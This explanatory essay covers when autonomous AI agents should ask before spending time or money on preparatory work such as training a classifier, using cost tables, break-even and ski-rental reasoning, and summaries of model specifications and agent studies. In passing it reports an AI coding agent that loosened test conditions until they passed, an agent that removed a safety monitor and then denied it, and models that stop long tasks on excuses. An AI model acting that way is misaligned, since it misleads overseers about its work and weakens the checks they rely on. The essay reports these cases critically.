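# When an Autonomous Agent Should Ask Before Costly Preparation

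## What a preparatory detour is and how an agent can misjudge it

A preparatory detour is work an AI agent does that does not advance its task directly but should make the task cheaper, faster or better later. The agent might write a tool, learn a skill, rent computing power or train a smaller model. The alternative is the direct route, doing the task with whatever is already at hand. An office worker with two hundred letters to address faces a similar choice between typing right away and spending the first hour learning mail merge. An agent, though, makes the choice with other people's time and money, and those people have rarely said how much preparation they would accept.

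"Agent" has a fairly settled meaning in the industry. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use OpenAI's Codex software, describes agentic tools as systems that can take on a multi-step task from a user, then use other software, inspect files, run commands and create or change documents on their own. Unlike a conventional chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent keeps working, and everything it does between two messages from a human uses resources before any human has reviewed it.

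The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent works and who bears the cost. The word comes from law and economics, and AI companies have adopted it with small changes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies it to everyone whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Under that wider definition, one principal can give an instruction while another pays for it, and the one who pays matters most when deciding how much to spend.

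The implicit budget is the unstated amount of time and money the payer would accept spending. Anthropic uses the term "background desiderata" for the broader class of standards that a response should meet although the user never states them and might not mention them even when asked about their goals. Its example is a programmer who would not want the model to switch programming languages halfway through. Spending limits often work the same way. A manager who asks for a report may have a definite limit but not think about it until a bill for $2,000 arrives.

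An agent that is unsure of the limit can check in by reporting a choice, or the resources the work requires, and letting the principal decide. A progress report that leaves nothing to decide is not a check-in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic. Without being prompted, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, and tested the repair. It then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix, which was the one decision the engineer would want to make.

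The line between preparation and the task is blurry. An agent that opens the relevant files before editing them is, strictly speaking, preparing, but nobody would want to be told about it. Preparation needs its own decision when it uses a noticeable fraction of the resources the direct route would use, or when it leaves behind something the principal did not ask for.

### The running example

In an invented case, a manager asks an agent on a Friday afternoon to sort a batch of 3,000 customer complaints into 12 categories by Monday. The direct route is for the agent to label the complaints itself, which costs $60 and takes 2 hours per batch. It can also first train a classifier, a small model that learns to assign the categories from labelled examples. Training costs $240 and takes 9 hours, after which each batch costs $2. The two routes give equally good results. The manager has not said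 whether more complaints will follow. The agent estimates a 25% chance that the job will recur monthly, for a total of 12 batches including this one, and a 75% chance that it will happen only once.

| | The job happens once | The job recurs (12 batches) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | $60 | $720 |
| Classifier first | $242 | $264 |

So the classifier loses $182 in one case and saves $456 in the other. The choice depends on whether the job will recur, which the manager could probably answer in one word and the agent can only guess. Quality doesn't favor either option, and neither does the deadline, since nine hours of machine time fit easily into a weekend. The manager has also said nothing about money, so even if the agent knew the job would recur, it wouldn't know whether this manager minds a $240 charge on a request that looked like a $60 one.

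An agent should make choices of this kind using expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 25% chance of twelve batches in a year and a 75% chance of one, the expected number of batches is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.75. The agent can use this figure to compare options before it knows how many batches there will be.

### Needless detours, missed detours and needless questions

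A needless detour is preparation that the principal would not have wanted to pay for, given what the agent knew or could easily have found out. Training the classifier would be a clear case if the manager had plainly called the complaints a one-off, since the agent would be spending $242 on a $60 job. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (2026), the programmer Edward Yang imagines a user who asks a coding agent for a simple command-line calculator. The agent writes it, then starts on an automated test suite, a crash-reporting system and a system for collecting usage data, which would baffle most users.

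Yang then supposes that the user plans to release the calculator to the public. Leaving out the test suite would now be negligent, and for a more complicated program the crash reports might be essential too. The request is the same, but its purpose has changed. Yang describes a good senior engineer as someone who works out what a project needs from its context, even when nobody has asked for it. An agent therefore cannot avoid needless detours by keeping a list of forbidden ones, because the same test suite can be wasteful for one purpose and necessary for another.

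The opposite error is the missed detour, in which the agent takes the direct route when it should have prepared first, or at least suggested it. If the complaints do come every month and the agent labels them by hand each time, the manager pays $720 over the year for work that could have cost $264.

Yang's *Stop Digging* describes this failure in the coding models of early 2025. Halfway through building feature X, a programmer may find the work painful because another change, Y, should have come first. A human can drop X and do Y, but the models of the time kept working on the task they had been given. Yang gives an example involving a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that estimates a result by drawing many random numbers. Yang had changed how the program drew them and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the tests, some of which compared the output with stored results from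 exact random draws. But the changed program drew different numbers on every run, so the same test could pass once and fail the next time. Claude Code did not notice this. It tried to force the tests to pass and, when that failed, greatly loosened their conditions. The detour it missed was to rework the simulation so that its draws were repeatable.

Because the agent missed the detour, the tests passed but checked much less than before. This is worse than a high bill because nobody is alerted to the problem. The need for the detour appeared only midway through the task, so an agent that considers preparation only at the start would also have missed it.

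Yang sees some merit in the digging, because a model that does what the user asked, rather than what it guesses the user wants, leaves the user with more control. Yang's complaint about the simulation is that Claude Code never proposed the rework, and Yang does not say that it should have gone ahead unasked. A check-in meets this fairly modest demand and keeps the user in control. Yang also suggests having a reasoning model draw up a plan before the coding starts, or having a separate model watch for trouble, since watching takes up some of the limited text that a model can work with at one time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the case illustrates the error well but is little evidence of how often it happens now.

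An agent can also ask a needless question, one that takes more of the principal's time than the answer is worth. If the agent asked the manager for permission to spend $60 on labelling, it would be asking whether to do the job it had just received. Yang gives another example. Colleagues expect a senior engineer hired to lead a project of several years to spend the first weeks reading documents and talking to people. But a coding agent that asked its user about "relevant partner teams" and "org-wide priorities for this half" would seem odd, because those questions, though sensible, are far too big for the sort of job people usually give a coding agent.

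A needless question causes delay as well as irritation. Suppose the agent asks on Friday evening and stops work, and the manager doesn't read the message until Monday morning. The weekend is lost, and a two-hour job is now late. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a tutorial on multi-day agent projects, counts every night without a running session as possible progress lost. It also describes "agentic laziness", in which a model finishes part of a long task and then finds an excuse to stop. An agent waiting on a trivial question looks much the same to a manager who finds the job unfinished on Monday.

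Agents should still ask some questions. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to ask for clarification where there is genuine ambiguity, and also warns that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. Agents on longer jobs also need direction, whether or not they ask for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Whether the question about recurring complaints is worth asking depends on how much work the answer might save and how much the interruption would disrupt the manager.

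A failure to ask does not need its own category, at least where money is concerned, because the damage shows up either as a detour the principal did not want or as a useful one that never happened. In one awkward case, the agent trains the classifier without asking, the complaints recur, and the manager ends up $456 better off. The agent still spent $240 without approval, on a guess it thought 75% likely to be wrong. Its decision should be judged by what it knew on Friday. By the same standard, an agent that reasonably took the direct route did not make a mistake just because the less likely outcome occurred.

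The three errors also differ in how easily people notice them. A needless detour shows up on the bill and a needless question shows up in the manager's inbox, but there is no such record when an agent skips preparation it needed, such as training a classifier. Complaints from users will therefore tend to push developers towards agents that prepare too little.

Training can also bias an agent. AI companies shape much of an agent's behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a person or a program scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If a drawback is never included in the score, such as dollars spent or an interrupted evening, it does not directly affect what the model learns.

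### Longer tasks and larger bills

A misjudged detour does little harm when a session lasts minutes and costs cents, but agents now work for hours, sometimes days. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. On a longer task, an agent has more occasions to prepare and can waste more money doing so, and a human is less likely to be watching.

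The sums have grown quickly at the companies that use agents most. OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400, according to the company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). This fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. These figures value the usage at list prices, the rates outside developers pay, so they overstate OpenAI's own spending if running its models costs it less than it charges.

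Outside the laboratories the amounts are smaller, and who pays them varies more. Willison, a moderately heavy user of agents, calculated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that they had consumed $2,180.16 worth of AI in 30 days at list prices, on two subscriptions that together cost $200 a month. Willison had assumed that large companies got similar discounts, but found that they pay the list price.

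By these numbers, the $240 classifier costs as much as a tenth of a day's usage for the median OpenAI researcher and more than three days' usage for Willison. The researcher might be annoyed if the agent asked before spending that much, but someone who expects to pay $200 a month for everything would probably be more annoyed if it didn't ask.

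## Working out how much time and money the principal allows

The manager's request on Friday mentions no spending limit, but one may exist elsewhere. The company that made the model has usually published rules for its behaviour. The product's developer may have added a cap, and the manager may have chosen some settings when opening the account. An agent should check all of these before guessing.

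### The scope of autonomy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version requires an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" that both it and the user understand. The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. OpenAI counts time and money among the side effects, along with sent emails and deleted files. It also counts the text a model generates, since generating it can cost the user something.

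A product's design can fix the scope in advance. For example, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a line of always-on agents whose users give them goals and define what the agents can do on their own. For a complex job, the agent can instead negotiate the scope with the user, as a consulting firm submits a scope of work before starting.

OpenAI suggests recording the result in named fields so the software running the agent can check and enforce it. The field names below come from the Model Spec, and the entries are invented for the complaints job.

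| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | The complaints file; the model that labels complaints |
| latest_time | Monday, 9 a.m. |
| max_cost | $80 |
| tool_constraints | Read the complaints file but do not change it |
| additional_details | Ask before preparing anything for later batches |

Had the manager filled in this form, the agent would have known on Friday evening that it could not train the classifier without asking.

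Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the latest_time field holds this timer or the deadline for the task, and the two can differ. If the agent finishes labelling at 9 p.m. on Friday, it doesn't need to be running on Sunday, a day before the deadline.

OpenAI prohibits some high-risk activities unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise them. The examples include hacking, deception, acquiring resources and spawning sub-agents, which are further agents that do parts of the work. An agent might well do the last two as preparation. Renting a server to train the classifier looks like acquiring a resource, so the agent could not do it on its own initiative, however large the expected saving. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the manager's company has already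 given the agent a machine to train on. The agent may not be acquiring anything then, but the $240 would still be a side effect that the scope has to cover.

A separate rule forbids the model to accumulate computing power, data or credentials for their own sake. The model may consider them only as a means to what its instructions require. A classifier that sorts this weekend's complaints meets that condition, but one justified by next year's complaints is more doubtful. The manager hasn't said there will be complaints next year, and OpenAI also tells the model never to pursue goals on its own that the user hasn't stated and the instructions don't logically require.

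If the agent is allowed to use sub-agents, it must make sure they all follow the same scope and obey any later order to stop. The obvious reading is that they share one spending limit, since otherwise ten sub-agents with a max_cost of $80 each could spend $800 in total.

The agent must keep to the agreed scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. But OpenAI also wants the agent to speak up when a broader scope would substantially improve the result. If an agent with an $80 limit discovers that the complaints arrive every month, it must not train the classifier, but it should tell the manager about the possible saving of $456.

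A scope can also be too narrow. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm one trivial action after another may get into the habit of approving everything. A $5 limit on the complaints job would mean at least a dozen approval requests before the $60 of labelling was done, and the manager would probably not be reading the last few.

### A trip to London with $4,000 to spend

OpenAI illustrates negotiated scope with a business trip. A user asks the model to plan and book a visit to London from March 15 to 18, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport. The user says to go ahead and book everything through a saved travel account, but does not mention a price.

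In the response that OpenAI marks as compliant, the model proposes a plan before booking anything. The plan covers flights on the given dates, three hotel nights, and airport and local transport, and it assumes the flights should be non-stop. The model also proposes a total spending limit of $4,000 and says it will complete the reservations within 24 hours. It then asks for corrections and for permission to book if it can find an itinerary that fits.

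OpenAI wants the model to check with the user even though the user had already told it to go ahead. The instruction made clear what to book and which account to use, but not how much to spend, and several thousand dollars is a lot to spend without confirmation. The model can confirm the amount and its other assumptions in one message, which the user can answer with a yes.

The $4,000 is a ceiling. OpenAI also tells the model to minimise side effects within the agreed scope and to keep each action in proportion to the objective. The model should not spend the remaining $1,400 on a better seat if a suitable trip costs $2,600, and it must ask again if the cheapest suitable trip costs $4,300.

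The figure came from the model, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the model should arrive at one. A user in a hurry may approve whatever number appears, so a guess that is too high can give the agent more authority than the user would have offered. If the guess is too low, the agent has to ask again. So even an agent that always asks needs a reasonable estimate of what the principal would accept.

### The revision of October 2026

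OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A common example is a task with no stated budget.

The system for ranking instructions remains. Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. Root rules, at the top level, apply regardless of what anyone writes to the model. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by developers' instructions and then users'. If a developer caps spending at $100 a job and the manager offers $300, the $100 cap still applies. Guidelines rank lowest, and hints in the context can override them. Under the 2025 text, a file or web page that the agent reads has no authority unless a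 higher instruction gives it some, so a line in the complaints file offering unlimited computing power would not by itself authorise the agent to use it.

The revision changed "Control and communicate side effects", which covers spending, from a root rule in the 2025 version to a user-level rule, so a user or developer can now override it, but only explicitly. If the manager writes, "Ignore the cost and don't worry about being economical," the agent no longer has to keep its spending in proportion to the job, as the 2025 version required. A hurried tone or an expensive subscription isn't enough, because implicit signals can override only guidelines.

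The writer Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes the change and calls it a demotion in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which quotes the line from the changelog. Mowshowitz also reports the opinion of Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, that the change makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. This is mostly right for users spending their own money. The manager could always have agreed to a scope with a $5,000 limit. The change matters more when a developer overrides the rule in a product that someone else pays for, since a root rule would have protected the person who gets the bill.

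Some related protections remain at the root level or are new. The agent must treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. So an agent that suspects the complaints job is a test must still treat the $240 as real money. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since an action's direct effects are just as real. Under a new note, the model also must not get around a restriction through delegation or other indirect means, which would rule out having a sub-agent charge the training to another account.

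Under the new version, the model also needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user heavily beyond what the request naturally implies, according to a Japanese comparison with the text of August 2026, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). The model should also explain the trade-offs between cost, speed and quality where necessary. The comparison doesn't cover the rules on agreed scope, so it doesn't show whether they changed.

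By this standard, the manager's request covers $60 of labelling, because that is what the job costs. Training the classifier costs four times as much. An instruction to "do whatever it takes" would be explicit but hardly specific. One that meets both conditions is "train a classifier if it costs less than $250." The agent still has to estimate what this manager would accept, because whether an extra $240 is a heavy burden depends on the person.

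Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The older London example has the same weakness. Almost anyone would want an agent to check with them before booking a $4,000 trip, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it should check before spending $240.

OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier the company had described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. So a developer who wants an agent to respect a budget should test whether it does.

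### Claude's constitution on resources and waiting

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement and has no counterpart to the max_cost field. Its standards for a good professional include staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid gaining or keeping power in unauthorised ways, and refuse power it shouldn't have. Renting a server for nine hours is far from the seizures of power that worry Anthropic most, so ordinary preparation falls mainly under the professional standard.

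Under another passage, Claude should not take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. A $240 charge is rarely high-stakes, but "would prohibit if asked" is a useful test for smaller sums too. The agent has to imagine the manager's answer and shouldn't treat silence as permission to spend.

The constitution gives more guidance about delay. Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a human can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, and wants Claude to look for reasonable ways to avoid the delay. Claude could ask someone a question and keep working on other things, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks pausing is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Spending money destroys nothing, but the manager can't get the $240 back once the training has run. The agent could send its question on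 Friday evening and, while it waits, read a sample of complaints, which it would need to do on either route.

### Evidence about an unstated limit

Often none of these texts gives a figure for time or money. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that in such settings the company expects a model to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. The 2025 Model Spec also tells the model to assume that users have roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. This assumption works well for many details, such as whether a traveller would like a non-stop flight, but badly for money. People differ widely in what they spend on AI, so the agent needs evidence about its particular principal.

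The agent should first look at the wording of the request. "Sort these complaints" describes a single job, while "set up a way to sort our complaints" suggests that some preparation is welcome. If the manager had written "the October complaints", the agent would have a reason to expect November's. Words such as "quick" and "rough" suggest a small budget, although "quick" may refer only to the deadline.

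The agent can infer more about time than about money from the deadline itself. It can be nearly certain that the manager would accept a weekend of machine time, because even if a training run failed, enough of the weekend would remain to label everything by hand. But it can't conclude that the manager would accept the charge, since people set Monday deadlines for both cheap and expensive jobs.

The agent can judge the size of an expense by comparing it with what the manager already pays for the service. Another $240 would raise a department's $5,000 monthly AI bill by about 5%, but it would more than double a $200 bill. On a flat subscription, extra work may cost nothing until it uses up the plan's allowance, and then the agent is unavailable for the rest of the week. The agent should therefore estimate the work's use of whichever the principal would run short of, money or allowance.

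Earlier approvals are better evidence because they show what this person did when a real charge came up. If the manager agreed to $150 for a similar job in September, the limit for that job was at least $150 and may have been much higher. A refusal gives an upper bound on the limit.

But approval for one job doesn't automatically carry over to the next. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the new Model Spec's rules on memory and context, reports that the model should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference unless the user says so. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. If an expensive action rests on an unclear assumption, the model should disclose the assumption or ask before acting.

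One example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. Its standing approval covers routine payments, and a payment with changed details isn't routine. Similarly, a manager who has approved a dozen labelling jobs at about $60 has not approved a training run.

An earlier restriction can matter too. 日本時事新聞 describes another example from the new Model Spec, in which a user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and refusing outright as violations. The model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception. Similarly, if the manager had said in the spring to keep every job under $100, an agent that sees a good case for the classifier should mention that limit and ask whether it still applies.

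Finally, the agent can estimate what the result is worth. At 30 seconds per complaint, a person would take 25 hours to sort all 3,000, which would cost $750 at $30 an hour. A sensible manager with no other use for the result would not pay an agent more than that. This is only a loose upper bound, because people don't like paying $242 for something they could have had for $60, even if it would be worth $750 to them.

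### Turning the evidence into a range

These clues rarely point to a single figure, so the agent should estimate the implicit budget as a range with probabilities. For the complaints job, it should estimate the highest total charge the manager would accept this weekend without feeling that the agent should have asked first. That limit depends on whether the job will recur, because a manager who expects eleven more batches has a reason to want the classifier.

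The percentages below are the kind of rough guesses an agent could make from a plainly worded request with no spending history. The last column combines the two cases, weighting a single job at 75% and a recurring one at 25%.

| Highest acceptable total | If the job happens once | If the job recurs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to $99 | 80% | 30% | 67.5% |
| $100 to $241 | 15% | 20% | 16.25% |
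| $242 or more | 5% | 50% | 16.25% |

The first row starts at $60, the cost of the direct route. The $242 classifier route has about a 16% chance of fitting within the budget. That chance would rise to 50% if the agent learned that the complaints will come every month, but the agent still would not know whether this manager wants to pay for a year's savings out of this weekend's budget.

The table's average is a poor guide to how much an agent can spend. With $80, $170 and $300 as typical values for the three rows, the average acceptable total is about $130, but an agent that spent $130 would exceed the manager's limit more than two-thirds of the time. Most managers would stop at about $80, and the average is higher because a few would accept much more.

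OpenAI's 2025 text suggests a better way to use the range. When the model is still uncertain, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoid significant risks that nobody has approved. A $60 charge is acceptable in every row of the table, but a $242 charge is acceptable in only one. Until the agent learns more, it should therefore treat its budget as $60 plus a small margin in case a batch runs slightly longer than expected.

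New evidence can change the percentages considerably. Suppose the agent finds that the manager approved a $300 training run for another project last spring, and that a manager whose limit this weekend is $242 or more is four times as likely to have given such an approval as one whose limit is lower. The agent multiplies the 16.25 for the high limit by four, which gives 65, and adds the 83.75 for the lower limits, for a total of 148.75. The chance that the classifier fits within the budget rises from 16.25% to 65 out of 148.75, or about 44%. If the agent assumed that the classifier fit, it would still be wrong more often than not.

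Even a confident estimate isn't permission. In a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If the agent became 90% sure that the manager would accept the charge, it would have a good reason to propose the classifier, but should still record the $240 as its own estimate of what the manager would accept.

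No published study appears to have measured how accurately language models infer unstated spending limits. We therefore don't know whether a model that puts the chance at 16% is right about one time in six, or whether it tends to overestimate the principal's budget or patience. A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by asking each new user once how much the agent may spend on a job before checking with them.

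## Estimating whether the preparation pays for itself

Even a manager willing to pay $242 gets a bad deal if the classifier sorts only one batch. So an agent that knows its spending limit, or can reasonably guess it, still has to work out whether the preparation is worth the price.

### The break-even point

Preparation pays for itself once the savings from using it have covered its price:

number of uses to break even = price of preparation ÷ saving per use

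Training the classifier costs $240. Each batch then costs $2, compared with $60 by the direct route, so the classifier saves $58 a batch and recovers its training cost after about 4.1 batches (240 / 58). After four batches, the classifier route has cost $248 in total and the direct route $240. After five, the totals are $250 and $300, so the classifier route is cheaper overall from the fifth batch on.

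The same division works for time. If the trained classifier needs only minutes per batch, 9 hours of training save about 2 hours a batch, so the agent also recovers the time by the fifth batch. In other jobs the results for time and money can differ. For instance, renting a faster machine might save hours without ever saving money.

The agent expects 3.75 batches, so training would save 3.75 × $58 = $217.50. That is $22.50 less than the cost of training, so if the agent had to decide on Friday how to handle every future batch, it should choose the direct route. But the 25% chance of recurrence was a guess, and the two routes would have the same expected cost if it were only slightly higher, at 28.5%.

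The formula also works only if the classifier stays useful. If the manager replaces three of the 12 categories in March, the agent will have to retrain it, and the savings from batches sorted before then must alone cover the original $240. An agent should count only the uses it expects before the tool goes out of date.

### Renting or buying when nobody knows how long the job will last

Sometimes an agent can't sensibly estimate how often a job will recur. Computer scientists study this as the ski rental problem. A skier can rent skis by the day or buy a pair, but doesn't know how many more days of skiing there will be. Renting for years is wasteful, and so is buying skis and giving up the next day.

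In the complaints job, labelling a batch directly is like renting for a day, and training the classifier is like buying. Direct labelling costs $58 more per batch than using the classifier, and the training costs $240. (Each batch costs another $2 either way, so the calculation leaves that out.) The standard rule is to keep renting until the next payment would bring the total rent to at least the purchase price, and then to buy instead of making that payment. An agent that follows this rule always spends less than twice what it would have spent with perfect foresight.

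To prove this, let r be the rent, B the purchase price, and k the number of times the agent rents before it buys. By the rule, k × r is less than B, and (k + 1) × r is at least B. If the job needs k uses or fewer, the agent only rents and pays less than B, so it could not have done better.

Now suppose the job needs more than k uses. The agent pays k × r in rent and then B to buy, which totals less than 2B because k × r is less than B. With foresight it would have bought at the start for B, since renting every time would have cost at least (k + 1) × r, which is no less than B. The agent has therefore paid less than twice the best possible amount.

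For the complaints, k is 4, since four payments of $58 come to $232 and a fifth would make $290. If a fifth batch arrives, the agent trains the classifier and spends 4 × $58 + $240 = $472 in total. With foresight it would have spent $240, so the ratio is 1.97. At these prices, the agent can get a slightly better guarantee by switching one batch sooner. Its worst case is then a job that stops after four batches, which costs $414 against a best possible $232, a ratio of 1.78. No switching point removes the risk of overspending, because the complaints may always stop just after the agent has trained the classifier.

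The rule needs no probabilities, but an agent that has some can do better on average. In the example, the job happens either once or 12 times, so if a second batch arrives, the agent knows there will be 12. It could label the first batch directly and train the classifier only if a second one came. It would pay $60 if the job happened once and $60 + $240 + 11 × $2 = $322 if it recurred, an average of $125.50. Labelling everything directly costs $225 on average, and training on Friday costs $247.50. Waiting costs little here because labelling one batch directly costs only $60.

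But an agent that starts each month's job with no record of earlier batches will see only one batch each time and never train the classifier. A line in the project's notes with the date and cost of each batch would prevent this.

### Thinking has a price too

Producing an estimate also takes time and money. *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, deals with this problem. Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason. The paper treats each computation as an action that uses resources, mainly time. The net value of a computation is the expected improvement in the program's final action, minus the value of those resources. A computation that cannot change the program's choice is worth nothing, even if it makes an estimate more precise.

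The same test applies to researching the price of training. Suppose an agent must decide on Friday how to handle the whole year. With 3.75 expected batches, it should train the classifier only if training costs less than $217.50. If the agent is sure that the price is between $230 and $250, it gains nothing by finding the exact figure.

But suppose the price is equally likely to be $200 or $280. The average is still $240, so without further research the agent takes the direct route. If it learned that the price was $200, it would switch to the classifier and gain $17.50. If it learned that the price was $280, it would still take the direct route and gain nothing from the research. The research is therefore worth $8.75 on average, and the agent should not spend more than that on it. The agent can use the same reasoning to calculate the value of information from the manager, and so whether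 a question is worthwhile.

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. Russell and Wefald therefore approximated the value, for example by judging each step as if the program had to act right after it. This shortcut undervalues steps that help only in combination. For instance, a training run requires labelled examples, which are useless without the run, so an agent that judged each step alone might never start on either.

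*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether language models can judge when further checking is worthwhile. In its simplest game, one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can look inside a box before it commits to one, but each look multiplies the prize by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.8, the best policy is to commit once some box has more than an 80% chance of holding the prize, and to look otherwise. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, played optimally in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting. Without the probabilities, it played optimally in 23%. Some of that gap was inevitable because the best policy depends on the probabilities. But when the model had the probabilities and could not reason first, it played optimally in only 20% of games.

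In a second task, closer to an agent's ordinary work, the model had to write code to read a data file whose name only hinted at its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code without testing, and the relative penalties for the two varied. Ding and colleagues trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning on a score that included these penalties. It learned to test before running any code, whatever the penalties were. Another version, which also received estimated probabilities for each format, adapted to the penalties. Its average score was only slightly higher, at 0.268 against 0.259, but the difference in behaviour matters because an agent that always prepares, or never does, has not learned to compare the penalties, even if it scores well on average.

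An agent that needs several tools also has to decide when to stop adding them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, studied agents that receive access to a set of existing tools before starting a task. Their one-step-ahead rule is to add the next tool only if the expected improvement in the result, divided by the tool's cost, is at least a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.12. A tool that raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points and costs 3 units scores 0.10, so the agent should leave it out. A tool that adds only 20 points but costs 1 unit scores 0.20, so the agent should add it, even though a ranking by usefulness alone would put it second.

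Some tools help only in combination, so Feng and colleagues trained their system to compare stopping now with the best result available from any longer list of tools. They tested it on 1,343 tasks in five areas. In the main area, 67 retail customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, its average payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.352 for a rule that stopped once the tools in hand looked sufficient and 0.513 for perfect choices. It had no advantage on 28 airline tasks. In a live retail test, agents received an average of 4.4 of the seven available tools and succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 58% when they had all seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents did about as well with fewer tools, which is some evidence against acquiring tools just in case.

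### Whether an agent notices that a tool is worth building

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai et al., 2023) had already shown how reuse can save money. An expensive model, GPT-4, wrote a small program for each type of problem from a few worked examples. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, then used the program on new problems of that type. The pair did about as well as GPT-4 doing both jobs and cost much less, because the expensive step happened only once per type of problem. The classifier likewise requires one large payment followed by many small ones.

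In that study, the researchers had already decided that they wanted a tool. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents would build one without being told to. In its game, the agent must open every door in a vault within a limited number of actions. Each time the agent examines a door, it gets a random key, often one it already has, and a part of one of several types. It can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can combine the right two parts into a machine that produces the key to any door.

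With ten doors and four types of part, opening the vault by hand takes about 39 actions on average, and building the machine first takes at most about 32. The agent has 47 actions, which gives it about an 81% chance of collecting all the keys in time by hand and roughly a 99% chance with the machine. Building was the better plan, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. Larger models were generally better at collecting the parts and at using a finished machine, but they fell short at combining the right parts once they had them.

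Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues then gave models long-division problems and a set of unlabelled tools, one of which would return the answer. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 found the working tool 29% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter version found it 2% of the time, mostly because it did the division itself without trying the tools. When the researchers added to the prompt that exactly one tool could solve the problem, the larger model found it 60% of the time.

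Not all of this was a failure. The larger model solved 88% of the division problems overall, compared with 46% for the smaller one, and a model that can do the sum has little reason to press unmarked buttons. The Qwen3.5 models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The vault experiment is better evidence of a mistake, because the calculation there favoured building. Both experiments suggest how a competent agent might miss the classifier. Because it can label 3,000 complaints perfectly well, it may never compare doing so with an alternative. A prompt can help, although "one of these tools works" is a much stronger hint than a general reminder to consider preparation.

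### How well models forecast cost, time and success

An agent that does make the comparison needs figures for it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models forecast how many tokens they would use on 500 software-repair tasks. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, so this was close to forecasting the bill. Although the models could look through the code before answering, the best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. All eight models tended to guess too low.

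No forecaster could have been very accurate, because token use varies by chance. When the same model repeated the same task four times, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Forecasting also had its own cost, which was less than 6% of the task's cost for GPT-5.2 but more than twice the task's cost for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. At that rate, an agent would pay over $120 to predict the cost of a $60 labelling job.

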